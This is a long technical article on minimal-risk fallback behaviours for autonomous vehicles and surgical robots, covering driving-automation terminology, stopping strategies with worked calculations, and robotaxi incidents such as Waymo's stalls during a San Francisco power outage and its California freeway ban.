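# Minimal-risk fallback behaviours for autonomous vehicles and surgical robots

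## What a fallback is, and the terms used to describe one

A fallback is the behaviour a machine switches to when its normal controller stops being reliable. In a self-driving car, or in a surgical robot that performs part of an operation by itself, the normal (or nominal) controller is often a single learned program that processes the sensor readings, works out what surrounds the machine and selects the next movement. The fallback only has to bring the machine to a condition in which little further harm is likely, using whatever sensors, computers and motors still work.

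Suppose a driverless car on a motorway loses its main lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding objects. The cameras, brakes and steering still work, but the car is travelling at 110 km/h in traffic and the program that planned its lane changes depended on the lidar. Control has to pass to a simpler system that slows the car, moves it out of the way if possible, and stops it. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, describes a very similar case, in which a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder, brake gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

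A surgical robot's camera image may go black while its gripper is holding a blood vessel closed. Freezing the arm then leaves a rigid instrument attached to tissue that still moves with the patient's breathing. Withdrawing the arm pulls on the vessel and moves the instrument along a path nobody can see. Opening the gripper may start a bleed that nobody can see.

Autonomous vehicles and surgical robots both need to hand control from a capable controller with bad information to a simpler one that needs less information. They differ in what happens when they stop. A stationary gripper keeps exerting force on the patient, whereas a stopped car has no momentum left and its passengers can usually wait, unless it has stopped in a live lane and is obstructing the traffic behind it.

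### The terms of the driving standards

The most exact vocabulary for such handovers comes from driving. The main reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International and usually called J3016. It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The basic term is the *dynamic driving task*, which means all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. Its six parts are steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing a destination or departure time.

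The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. It can include limits on location, weather, time of day, and the kind of road or traffic. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The point at which a system leaves its ODD is not always clear-cut. For example, a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines may cross a short faded stretch by using its map or following the car ahead, and alert the human only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

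In J3016, *fallback* is the response to a failure that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving task, or to an exit from the ODD. A human may respond by taking over the driving or by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, while an automated system may respond only by reaching a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, a human has to be ready to step in, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after alerting them. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to perform the fallback itself. SAE International treats driving and falling back as separate abilities, so a system may be capable of one but not the other. During the fallback, the vehicle may travel outside its ODD for a while, and its designers may restrict its speed or steering, an arrangement engineers call limp-home mode.

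A *minimal risk condition* (MRC) is a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or an automated system may bring a vehicle after the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. This can mean stopping in the current lane, leaving the traffic lanes before stopping, or driving back to a depot. Despite the word "minimal", the definition only requires the risk to be reduced. In January 2020, BSI defined the MRC as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision, but by June it had changed this to a stable stop that reduces the risk of one. In 2022, it widened "crash" to "collision or other loss".

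A *minimal risk manoeuvre*, or MRM, is the movement that takes a vehicle from normal driving to an MRC. J3016 has no entry for the term, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as a manoeuvre that aims to minimise risks in traffic "by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". UN experts chose "minimal" over "minimum" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best available solutions, according to the *FRAV status report* (2020) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rule-making. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a stop the vehicle makes without analysing its surroundings should not be called an MRM, even if it happens to end in an MRC.

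They also found that sources disagree about who performs the manoeuvre. J3016 allows a user or the automated driving system to reach the MRC, while one implementation they cite assigns the task to a system separate from the one that drives. In the lidar case, if the program that lost its lidar must also perform the fallback, the same fault affects the fallback.

The terms are still changing. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Its drafters prefer the phrase "mitigated risk condition", and one proposed correction, which GlobalAutoRegs lists, would replace a leftover "minimal risk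 manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate because it implies only that the risk is lower than before and leaves open whether a better option was available.

### Why a minimal risk condition may not be a safe state

A *safe state* is a stricter notion. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", and Brettin and colleagues use this definition. Under the EU regulation, risk is unreasonable when occupants and other road users face more of it than they would with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

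The definition of an MRC contains no such threshold. Suppose a car with failed sensors stops in its lane at night, just past the crest of a hill. It is in an MRC because it is stable, stationary, and less dangerous than if it had kept driving. With fast traffic coming over the crest, however, it is probably not in a safe state. Stolte and colleagues accept that the risk in an MRC may exceed what society tolerates. The European definition of an MRM obscures this difference by equating "safe condition" with "minimal risk conditions".

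The gap matters in practice under the new UN rules. According to a proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the performance requirements determine when a vehicle has to reach an MRC, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The examples of acceptable end states range from a stop in the lane to the nearest parking spot. In an April 2026 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reached an MRC in an unsafe stopping place, a term the regulation does not define. A regulator who counted only failures to reach an MRC would therefore miss vehicles that reached one in a dangerous place, such as the car beyond the crest.

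### The ambiguity in J3016

The J3016 definition has a deeper problem, described in a legal commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. SAE International lets the way a Level 4 or 5 system achieves an MRC vary with the type and extent of the failure and with the ODD. If a manufacturer builds a system that can only stop in its own lane, then an in-lane stop is the best the system can do and so counts as its MRC. The system therefore always reaches its MRC, and reaching an MRC without human help is what separates Level 4 from Level 3. The classic Level 3 feature stops the car when the driver fails to respond, but does not consistently get it to the shoulder. By this reasoning it would become Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist.

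The commentary resolves this by splitting the term in two. The *attainable* MRC is the state this particular system can reach, given its own limits and damage as well as those of the vehicle and the road. The *expected* MRC is the state a vehicle should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses in the automated driving system itself. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the vehicle may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane then satisfies both. The same is true when a blizzard blocks a narrow road for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, an in-lane stop is only the attainable MRC. The expected MRC is still a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed, perhaps excusably. The same applies to the motorway car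 with the failed lidar whenever its remaining sensors do not cover the shoulder.

This proposal needs a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which the commentary acknowledges is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could sit on either side. J3016 already relies on such a boundary in its term *failure mitigation strategy*. This vehicle function is separate from the automated driving system and brings the car to a controlled stop in its path when a Level 3 user has ignored the alerts for too long or a catastrophic failure has disabled the driving system. SAE International does not count such a stop as reaching an MRC. A car stopped in the middle lane with its hazard lights on may therefore be in an MRC or not, depending on which part of the vehicle applied the brakes, even though it is the same obstacle to the drivers behind it.

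The expected MRC is better for judging a design, because it does not get easier to meet as the design gets worse. Standards bodies may yet adopt it. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute, shows that work on a successor to the 2021 text began in August 2023.

### Reaching safety, restoring the task, resuming it

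People use the word "recovery" for three different outcomes: reaching a safe state, restoring the conditions for driving, and resuming the trip. The lidar car may have reached a safe state once it has stopped on a wide hard shoulder, well clear of traffic. Restoring the conditions for driving requires a working lidar and some check that its readings are right. Even then, a person, or a program with the authority to do so, must decide that the car may pull out again before the trip can resume. A fallback can fully achieve the first outcome without contributing to the other two.

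European rules distinguish between them in places. Under the 2022 regulation, an operator may ask a vehicle that has completed its MRM to move to a better stopping place at no more than 6 km/h, without resuming the trip. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking, under which a vehicle may leave its MRC once a driver takes over in manual mode. If a brief positioning error makes a car seem to have left its ODD, the car need not enter an MRC and may continue as soon as the system confirms that it is inside.

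Handling objects makes the middle outcome harder, because returning the machine to an earlier state does not restore the objects it has moved or changed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that act in the physical world, gives the example of a robot whose grip slips on the cap of a vial. The cap may have moved and the threads may have partly disengaged, and returning the arm to its earlier pose undoes neither. The survey advises keeping the vial supported and limiting any further load on it, then looking again or probing gently before choosing how to continue. Some steps, such as mixing in the wrong reagent, cannot be undone. By the time the robot with the blood vessel regains its camera image, the vessel may have slipped or torn, so somebody has to check it before the operation continues.

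### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

After a failure, a *fail-safe* design gives up its function, moves to a defined condition and stays there. A *fail-operational* design keeps enough function to finish a manoeuvre. A slow shuttle can be fail-safe simply by having brakes that clamp when the power fails. A motorway car needs a fail-operational design because its steering, some of its sensing and a computer must keep working for perhaps another ten or twenty seconds.

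These meanings are common, but authors do not apply them uniformly. Stolte and colleagues found that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, defined neither term, and that the research literature was partly contradictory. Some authors call a system fail-operational if it maintains a core function until it reaches a defined state. Others require it to keep its full function and continue normal operation. Backup steering that lasts only until the car reaches the hard shoulder could meet the first definition, but the second would require it to last to the destination. A *fail-degraded* system also keeps working, but at reduced performance.

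Two older observations in their survey help with the surgical case. Kopetz, who writes on real-time computing, holds that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. A surgical robot's computer can shut down correctly and still leave a blood vessel bleeding. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. Whether cutting power to a surgical gripper is fail-safe therefore depends on whether the jaws stay shut, spring open or go slack, and on what they were holding.

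One machine can combine both designs. SAE International describes a Level 4 vehicle that loses its primary electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach an MRC. The failed supply does nothing more, but the vehicle keeps operating long enough to stop properly.

### State, constraint and invariant set

Work on fallbacks uses ideas from control theory and statistics. The *state* of a machine is the quantities that affect what happens next. For a car, these include its position, speed and heading, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. A controller works from a *state estimate*, which software computes from sensor readings, because it has no direct access to the state. If the estimate puts the car in the middle of the lane when its wheels are on the line, the error is most of a metre, and any fallback that relies on the same estimate will steer from the wrong place. In the surgical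 robot, joint sensors may still measure how far the jaws have closed after the camera fails, but they can't detect whether the vessel is still between them.

A *constraint* is a condition that the state must meet, such as keeping at least two metres from the car ahead. Some constraints are two-sided. The gripper must apply enough force to keep the vessel shut but not so much that it crushes the tissue, so applying no force violates the constraint.

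An *invariant set* is a set of states that the machine, under a given controller, never leaves once inside. For example, suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle a distance d away, and its fallback is to brake with constant deceleration a. The car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The states with d ≥ v²/(2a) form an invariant set, because during braking the distance left and the distance needed shrink at the same rate. At 20 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m. If the obstacle is 50 m away, the margin is 10 m. Two seconds later the car has covered 30 m and slowed to 10 m/s. It now needs 10 m and has 20 m, so the margin is unchanged. A car that starts braking 30 m away is outside the set and will hit the obstacle. Whether a car is in the set also depends on its brakes and the road. If ice cuts the deceleration to 2 m/s², the car that starts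 braking 50 m away will also hit the obstacle, because it needs 100 m to stop.

### Out-of-distribution inputs and probability density

An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the data on which engineers trained a learned component. An image full of smoke is OOD for a vision program that learned only from clear views of tissue. OOD is different from the ODD, which is a list of conditions that designers write down. A car on a dry, sunny motorway may be well within its ODD and still encounter something unlike anything in its training data, such as a lorry lying on its side across the road.

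A *probability density* measures how common values near a given point are. If the speeds in a set of motorway recordings follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the density is about 0.2 per m/s at 30 m/s and about 0.002 per m/s at 36 m/s, so speeds close to 30 m/s occur about ninety times as often as speeds close to 36 m/s. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow range gives the approximate probability of a value in that range. For example, the probability of a speed between 29.5 and 30.5 m/s is about 0.2. The density itself is not a probability, and it can exceed 1 if the bell curve is narrow enough.

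A learned *density model* does the same for whole states or camera images. A low score suggests that the machine is in an unfamiliar situation, but that situation may still be safe. In those motorway recordings, for example, a speed of zero has a density close to zero, yet a car on the hard shoulder should be stationary.

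## Choosing where and how a road vehicle should stop

A driverless car that has to abandon its trip can brake in a straight line, brake while following its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or drive on to a parking place. Each option needs more working equipment than the one before and usually leaves the car somewhere safer. The choice depends on which equipment still works, how fast the car is going, and how soon somebody can move it.

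### Four ways to stop

The main standard for these manoeuvres is ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), which applies to light-duty vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. ISO sorts MRMs into types and sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest, the *straight stop* (type 1) and the *in-lane stop* (type 2). In the final draft, ISO grouped the types into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) mentions a draft second part of the standard on shoulder stops. Continuing to a parking place belongs to neither group, although J3016 counts a return to a depot as an MRC.

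A straight stop needs brakes, power for them, and a signal that starts them. The car does not have to find its lane or plan a path, so it can still stop this way when the steering, the cameras and the main computer have all failed. On a bend, however, a car that continues straight can leave its lane. After s metres on a curve of radius r, it is about s²/(2r) off its line. On a motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 m, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 0.85 m of room beside it leaves its lane after about 40 m, or a second and a half. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 m to stop, and by then it is more than 6 m off its line, beyond the neighbouring lane or against the barrier.

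An in-lane stop also needs working steering, enough forward sensing to avoid hitting whatever is ahead, and a way to measure where the lane runs. A forward camera can measure this, and a stored map combined with motion sensors can do so for a few seconds. The main remaining danger is traffic from behind. Kröger and Brettin note that engineers do not usually consider a stop in a motorway lane safe. On urban and rural roads they rate it as less critical, because the speed difference is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles.

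To stop on the shoulder, the car must establish that a shoulder exists, is wide enough and is clear. If it has to cross other lanes to get there, it needs side and rear sensors and a computer that can plan a path through moving traffic. On a motorway, stopping on the shoulder usually leaves the least risk of any stop, but some risk remains, and a place that was acceptable when the car arrived may become more dangerous as the traffic changes.

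Driving on to an exit or a parking place, perhaps at lower speed, requires nearly the whole driving system. Kröger and Brettin cite two proposals for describing this reduced operation. One is a "restricted ODD", a smaller version of the original domain that the damaged vehicle can still handle, and the other is a set of small special-purpose domains, such as slower driving in freezing conditions. This option gives the best final position of the four, but the car has to travel with a known fault to reach it. Reaching an exit 5 km away takes more than four minutes at 20 m/s, and a second failure on the way may leave the car with only the simpler stops.

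### Why designers rank several stopping places

Designers rank several MRCs, and the system uses the best one the car can still reach with its working equipment. A car with only one permitted MRC would handle many failures badly. For example, a car limited to shoulder stops would have no fallback if its steering failed, and if only a straight stop were allowed, even a faulty rear camera would leave the car standing in a live lane.

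Gyllenhammar and colleagues proposed such a hierarchy in a 2021 paper that Kröger and Brettin summarise. They order MRCs by how restrictive they are, and judge whether one is acceptable from three quantities: how often the vehicle performs the manoeuvre, how risky its final position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. A simple formula shows how these interact. Let f be the number of stops per hour of driving, m the chance of a collision during the manoeuvre, h the collision rate per hour while the car stands there, and T the average time in hours until it moves. The expected number of collisions per hour of driving, as long as the chances are small, is

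f × (m + h × T).

Invented figures can illustrate the effect on the ranking. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour pass along a motorway lane and each has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting a car that has stopped in it. The hourly collision risk, h, is then 0.01. If the risk of the stopping manoeuvre, m, is 0.0005 and the car waits half an hour, each in-lane stop carries a total risk of 0.0055. On the shoulder, h might be 0.0005. Even if the manoeuvre is twice as dangerous and the car waits two hours for a tow, the total is only 0.002. But if a remote operator can get the car out of the lane within three minutes, the risk of the in-lane stop falls to 0.001, making it the better choice. The ranking therefore depends partly on the company's staffing, which the car's designers do not control.

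The best available stop can also change during the manoeuvre. A car may start towards the shoulder, detect a broken-down van there and have to stop in its lane. ISO's draft has a clause on switching between types of MRM.

ISO does not specify how a system should detect a failure and decide to begin an MRM. The industry has not agreed how to classify the many possible triggers. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30, which they divide into driving failures within the ODD, arrival at the limits of the ODD, and events that the designers did not consider. The trigger affects which stops are available. Flash ice lengthens every braking distance, a failing power supply limits the time left for a manoeuvre, and a lost radio link means nobody can help the car after it stops. Kröger and Brettin suggest that if the only reachable stop is unacceptable, the car perhaps should not have been driving there.

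### What braking distance decides when some sensing is lost

A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres. At 30 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 s and 112.5 m, while braking at 2 m/s² takes 15 s and 225 m. Which rate is safer depends on which sensors have failed.

Suppose first that the car has lost its long-range forward sensor, and its remaining cameras reliably detect obstacles out to a distance R. If the system needs half a second to react, a car travelling at speed v with deceleration a can stop for anything it detects as long as 0.5v + v²/(2a) is no more than R. At 30 m/s and 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 127.5 m. If the cameras reach 150 m, the car can therefore brake gently and make for the shoulder, since it can still brake harder if something appears ahead.

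If a sensor failure leaves a car relying on cameras that reach only 80 m, the same formula limits its speed to about 23 m/s. If the car was doing 30 m/s when it detected a stationary lorry at 80 m, and braked at 4 m/s², it would hit the lorry at nearly 20 m/s. It should therefore start braking at 4 m/s² as soon as the sensor fails, wherever it plans to stop. In less than two seconds it will be slow enough to stop within 80 m, and it can then ease off and head for the shoulder instead of stopping in its lane.

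Traffic behind is a reason to brake gently. For example, a driver who follows 60 m behind at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 195 m to stop. If the car in front stops in 112.5 m, the follower has only 172.5 m and hits it. If the car in front brakes at 2 m/s², the follower has plenty of room.

Whether a car that has lost its side and rear sensors should pull over depends on its lane. From the middle lane, it must cross a lane that may be occupied to reach the shoulder. If that lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour at 30 m/s, they are on average 108 m apart. If the car needs 30 m of clear road to move across, that stretch is occupied about a quarter of the time. Most of those conflicts would end with somebody braking or swerving, but if one in twenty ended in a crash, the crash risk would be about 1.2%. That is more than double the risk of standing in the lane for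 half an hour in the earlier example, so the car should stop in its lane.

A car in the lane next to the shoulder has no live lane to cross. If it moves over during the first five seconds of a 2 m/s² stop, it then uses about 100 m of shoulder. With one broken-down vehicle every 5 km, the chance of finding one in that stretch is about 2%, and a working forward camera would detect it, so the car should go to the shoulder. If the forward camera does not cover the shoulder either, the 2% risk is too high and an in-lane stop is again better.

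The loss of lane detection also favours a short stop because a car that steers by its motion sensors alone slowly drifts, owing to a small error in the sensor that measures its rate of turn. With a constant error of ω (in radians per second), the car drifts sideways by about ωv³/(6a²) before it stops. For an error of a tenth of a degree per second, the drift is half a metre at 4 m/s² and two metres at 2 m/s². If the lane leaves less than a metre on each side, a car braking at 2 m/s² ends up partly in the next lane.

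UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, uses the same 4 m/s² figure. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. In a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. The system switches on the hazard lights and slows the car in its lane. It is meant to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder very briefly or in a severe failure. The driver can end the manoeuvre by taking over. Otherwise the car stops and does not move off again without manual input.

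The original regulation applied only at speeds up to 60 km/h, from which a car braking at 4 m/s² takes about 35 m to stop. A later amendment allowed lane changes and raised the limit to 130 km/h, from which stopping at the same deceleration takes 163 m. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, which could count as adopted at the end of January 2027, is less specific about how and where a car should stop.

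### The San Francisco power outage

Robotaxis have tested stopping as a fallback on a large scale, and the best-documented case began with a power failure rather than a fault in a car. On 20 December 2025 the failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

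In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. These vehicles had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff or responders had to retrieve the vehicle in the remaining cases, about 60 at most, and some of those vehicles had parked outside the flow of traffic.

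It is difficult to tell from this total how much of the road the cars obstructed. Waymo points out that it includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour. It also argues that someone would have to review each event by hand to establish whether the car needed help. But the commission had also asked how long the stops lasted, and Waymo gave no durations. The total counts a car that blocks a junction for two minutes the same as one that blocks it for an hour.

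The effect on emergency services is also in dispute. Waymo knew of two cases in which responders had disengaged a car and moved it by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that three weeks before the filing, Waymo's representative had told the commission about a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports the city's account that its dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that the company and city officials agreed that operators relied too heavily on first responders to move disabled vehicles.

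Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". Waymo's timeline fits that view. The cars coped for the first few hours, the requests rose well above normal levels at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Each stop was a defensible response to uncertainty at one junction, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of them in the same evening.

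### Ambulances, fireworks and floods

In March 2026 a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way there. The shooting left three people dead and put 14 in hospital. According to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026), the car blocked the way until first responders steered it aside by hand. The car had not hit anything, and by the usual measures its stop was a success. The published accounts do not establish whether the delay harmed any of the victims.

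Tandon and colleagues use this case to argue that the MRC concept is too narrow. Stopping makes the car's own situation less uncertain, but other people may need the road it is standing on. A human driver in that position would respond to a police officer's wave, a siren or a shouted instruction. Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise and respond to such signals, and remote staff to be able to guide a car out of the way.

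Their evidence is a table of eleven entries from news reports, hearings and court records. It includes about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, and several cars that pulled over during severe weather in Austin in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The table is convincing as a list of ways a stop can go wrong, but it has no count of successful stops, so it can't be used to work out how often stopping fails. Several entries describe other kinds of incident, such as a car that drove away from police officers and a delivery robot that held up a fire engine. Another is the Cruise collision of October 2023, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

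On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks display. The Golden Gate Bridge was closed, crowds were leaving and many people lost mobile phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some cars ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo attributed the disruption to extreme congestion. Koopman pointed out that a car without communications cannot get help. A stop like this also gets worse with time, because a car that waits for hours with its computers running drains its battery and then cannot drive away when the road clears.

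Flooding creates a similar problem, since the road under a stationary car may become impassable. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm on 18 November 2026. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents, places one car at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, where it blocked traffic, and a disabled one at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. The second sounds more like a breakdown than a deliberate stop. Water that disables a car also removes most of the options in the hierarchy.

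Waymo tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet before suspending service that morning, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Five days later it acted earlier, pausing its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. Such a pause is a fallback for the whole fleet, and it works only when the company can foresee the hazard, which was possible with the storm but not with the power failure.

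### The California freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Reports that date the ban to 17 November give the day it became public. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) includes a statement from the department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones".

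California banned Waymo from freeways because its cars drove on where they should have held back, not because they stopped. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and it restricted its freeway service in other states as well. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before it resumes service on the state's freeways.

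The ban nevertheless complicates the case against stopping, because a system tuned to stop less often at unclear junctions may also be more likely to drive into places it should avoid. If a regulator penalises only obstruction or only incursions, the company has a reason to reduce the one that is penalised by allowing more of the other.

### Crash rates and obstruction

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes 82% below. Waymo also told CNN that the incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

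The critics mostly describe harms that these figures do not measure. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of CNN's investigation, describes hundreds of alleged incidents, including obstructed emergency responses and cars that entered construction zones or flooded streets. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith, a researcher on autonomous vehicles, argued that robotaxis are replacing one set of transport problems with another.

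Both accounts can be true. A large reduction in crashes is strong evidence that the cars drive more safely than people do. If the count includes other drivers hitting a stationary Waymo, it also suggests that stopping in traffic has not often led to serious injury. But the crash rate does not include delays to ambulances blocked by a car. Measuring that harm would require the number of blocked emergency vehicles, the length of each delay and the same figures for human drivers. Most of the record also comes from city streets. Waymo began offering public freeway rides only in November 2025 and has since had to halt them in California twice, so the record provides much less evidence about stopping in a freeway lane.

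### How a vehicle leaves a minimal risk condition

Standards cover reaching an MRC in much more detail than leaving one. Under the EU's rules, as Kröger and Brettin report them, a fully automated vehicle may leave an MRC only after its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO is stricter and requires human interaction every time. In Germany, the remote operator checks the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and approves or selects one, or suggests another if the vehicle requests it. In Switzerland, if the automated system cannot move the car by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

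The operator first has to find out where the car is, why it stopped, and what is happening inside and around it. If the cause has gone, the operator plans the return to traffic, watches how the car performs afterwards, and hands control back to the system or a driver. If the cause remains, the operator must arrange for the car's removal or decide whether it can still drive a short distance. Most of the information comes from the damaged vehicle, so after a sensor failure the operator may also lack the view that the sensor provided.

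Moving a stopped car can increase the danger. Kröger and Brettin consider a car that has stopped in a motorway lane after a component failed. The operator should check whether it can still reach the shoulder, but the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect the car to stay still may be surprised when it moves. If the car is on the shoulder, the operator may reasonably leave it there even after the fault has cleared, because rejoining fast traffic is also risky. In some cases every option is unacceptable, and the operator has to choose between leaving the car in a dangerous place and moving it dangerously.

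To explore such cases, Kröger and Brettin built "scenario trees" for five of their triggers. Each tree starts from one cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches on yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. In most of them the car completed its MRM safely. In some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits, so Kröger and Brettin asked whether somebody should monitor the cars continuously. Many branches ended with the car back on the road for a short time, in some cases with a partly defective driving system. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. They include no probabilities, so they show which decisions an operator may face but not how often each arises. The analysis covers only private cars, and Kröger and Brettin note that a fleet has further problems, such as a shoulder without room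 for several vehicles at once.

### When hundreds of vehicles ask at once

Robotaxi companies use remote staff for much smaller decisions than whether to leave MRC. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the service to phoning a friend, because a car in an unusual situation can contact a person for extra help. This works well as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut, a storm or a jammed mobile network affects them all at once.

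Such a system can fail abruptly. To see how, we can treat the 829 cars from the San Francisco outage as if they had all been in the area at once and assume, purely for illustration, that 40 assistants spend 30 seconds on each request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. If each car sends one request an hour on a normal day, the assistants receive about 14 a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. Suppose that during the outage each car meets a dark signal it needs help with after every five minutes of driving. The cars would then send about 150 requests a minute if none had to wait for an assistant, nearly twice what the staff can handle.

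The queue grows until enough cars are standing still to bring the rate of new requests down to 80 a minute. With N cars, c assistants, s seconds per answer and D seconds of driving between requests, the average wait settles at about

N × s / c − D − s.

With these figures, a car waits 292 seconds, or nearly five minutes, after every five minutes of driving. If the cars needed help only once in ten minutes, the same staff would just about keep up. A modest change in how often cars need help can therefore leave hundreds of them waiting at junctions. Waiting cars also slow the traffic around them, which may create more unusual situations and more requests for help.

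Koopman gave a similar estimate, telling ABC7 San Francisco after the Presidio gridlock that Waymo has "a few dozen" remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at the same time. At the March hearing, San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the city could rely on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain answered that their location had made no difference in the outage and that the company can increase assistance with demand, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported. The formula supports Jain on location, which affects the result only if distance slows the answers. To remove the wait in this example, "dynamic" staffing would have to raise the number of assistants from 40 to about 75 within minutes of the lights going out.

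More assistants may not be enough if the cars block one another. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis in the outage were obstructing others. Somebody then has to free them in the right order. An assistant who sees each car as a separate case may answer a request promptly and find that the car still cannot move.

Waymo has tried to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. This should prevent a repeat of the same event, but the cars will now cross more dark junctions without a confirmation, which the company had introduced as a precaution. The changes do little for other events that affect many cars at once, such as the crowds and lost phone service in the Presidio.

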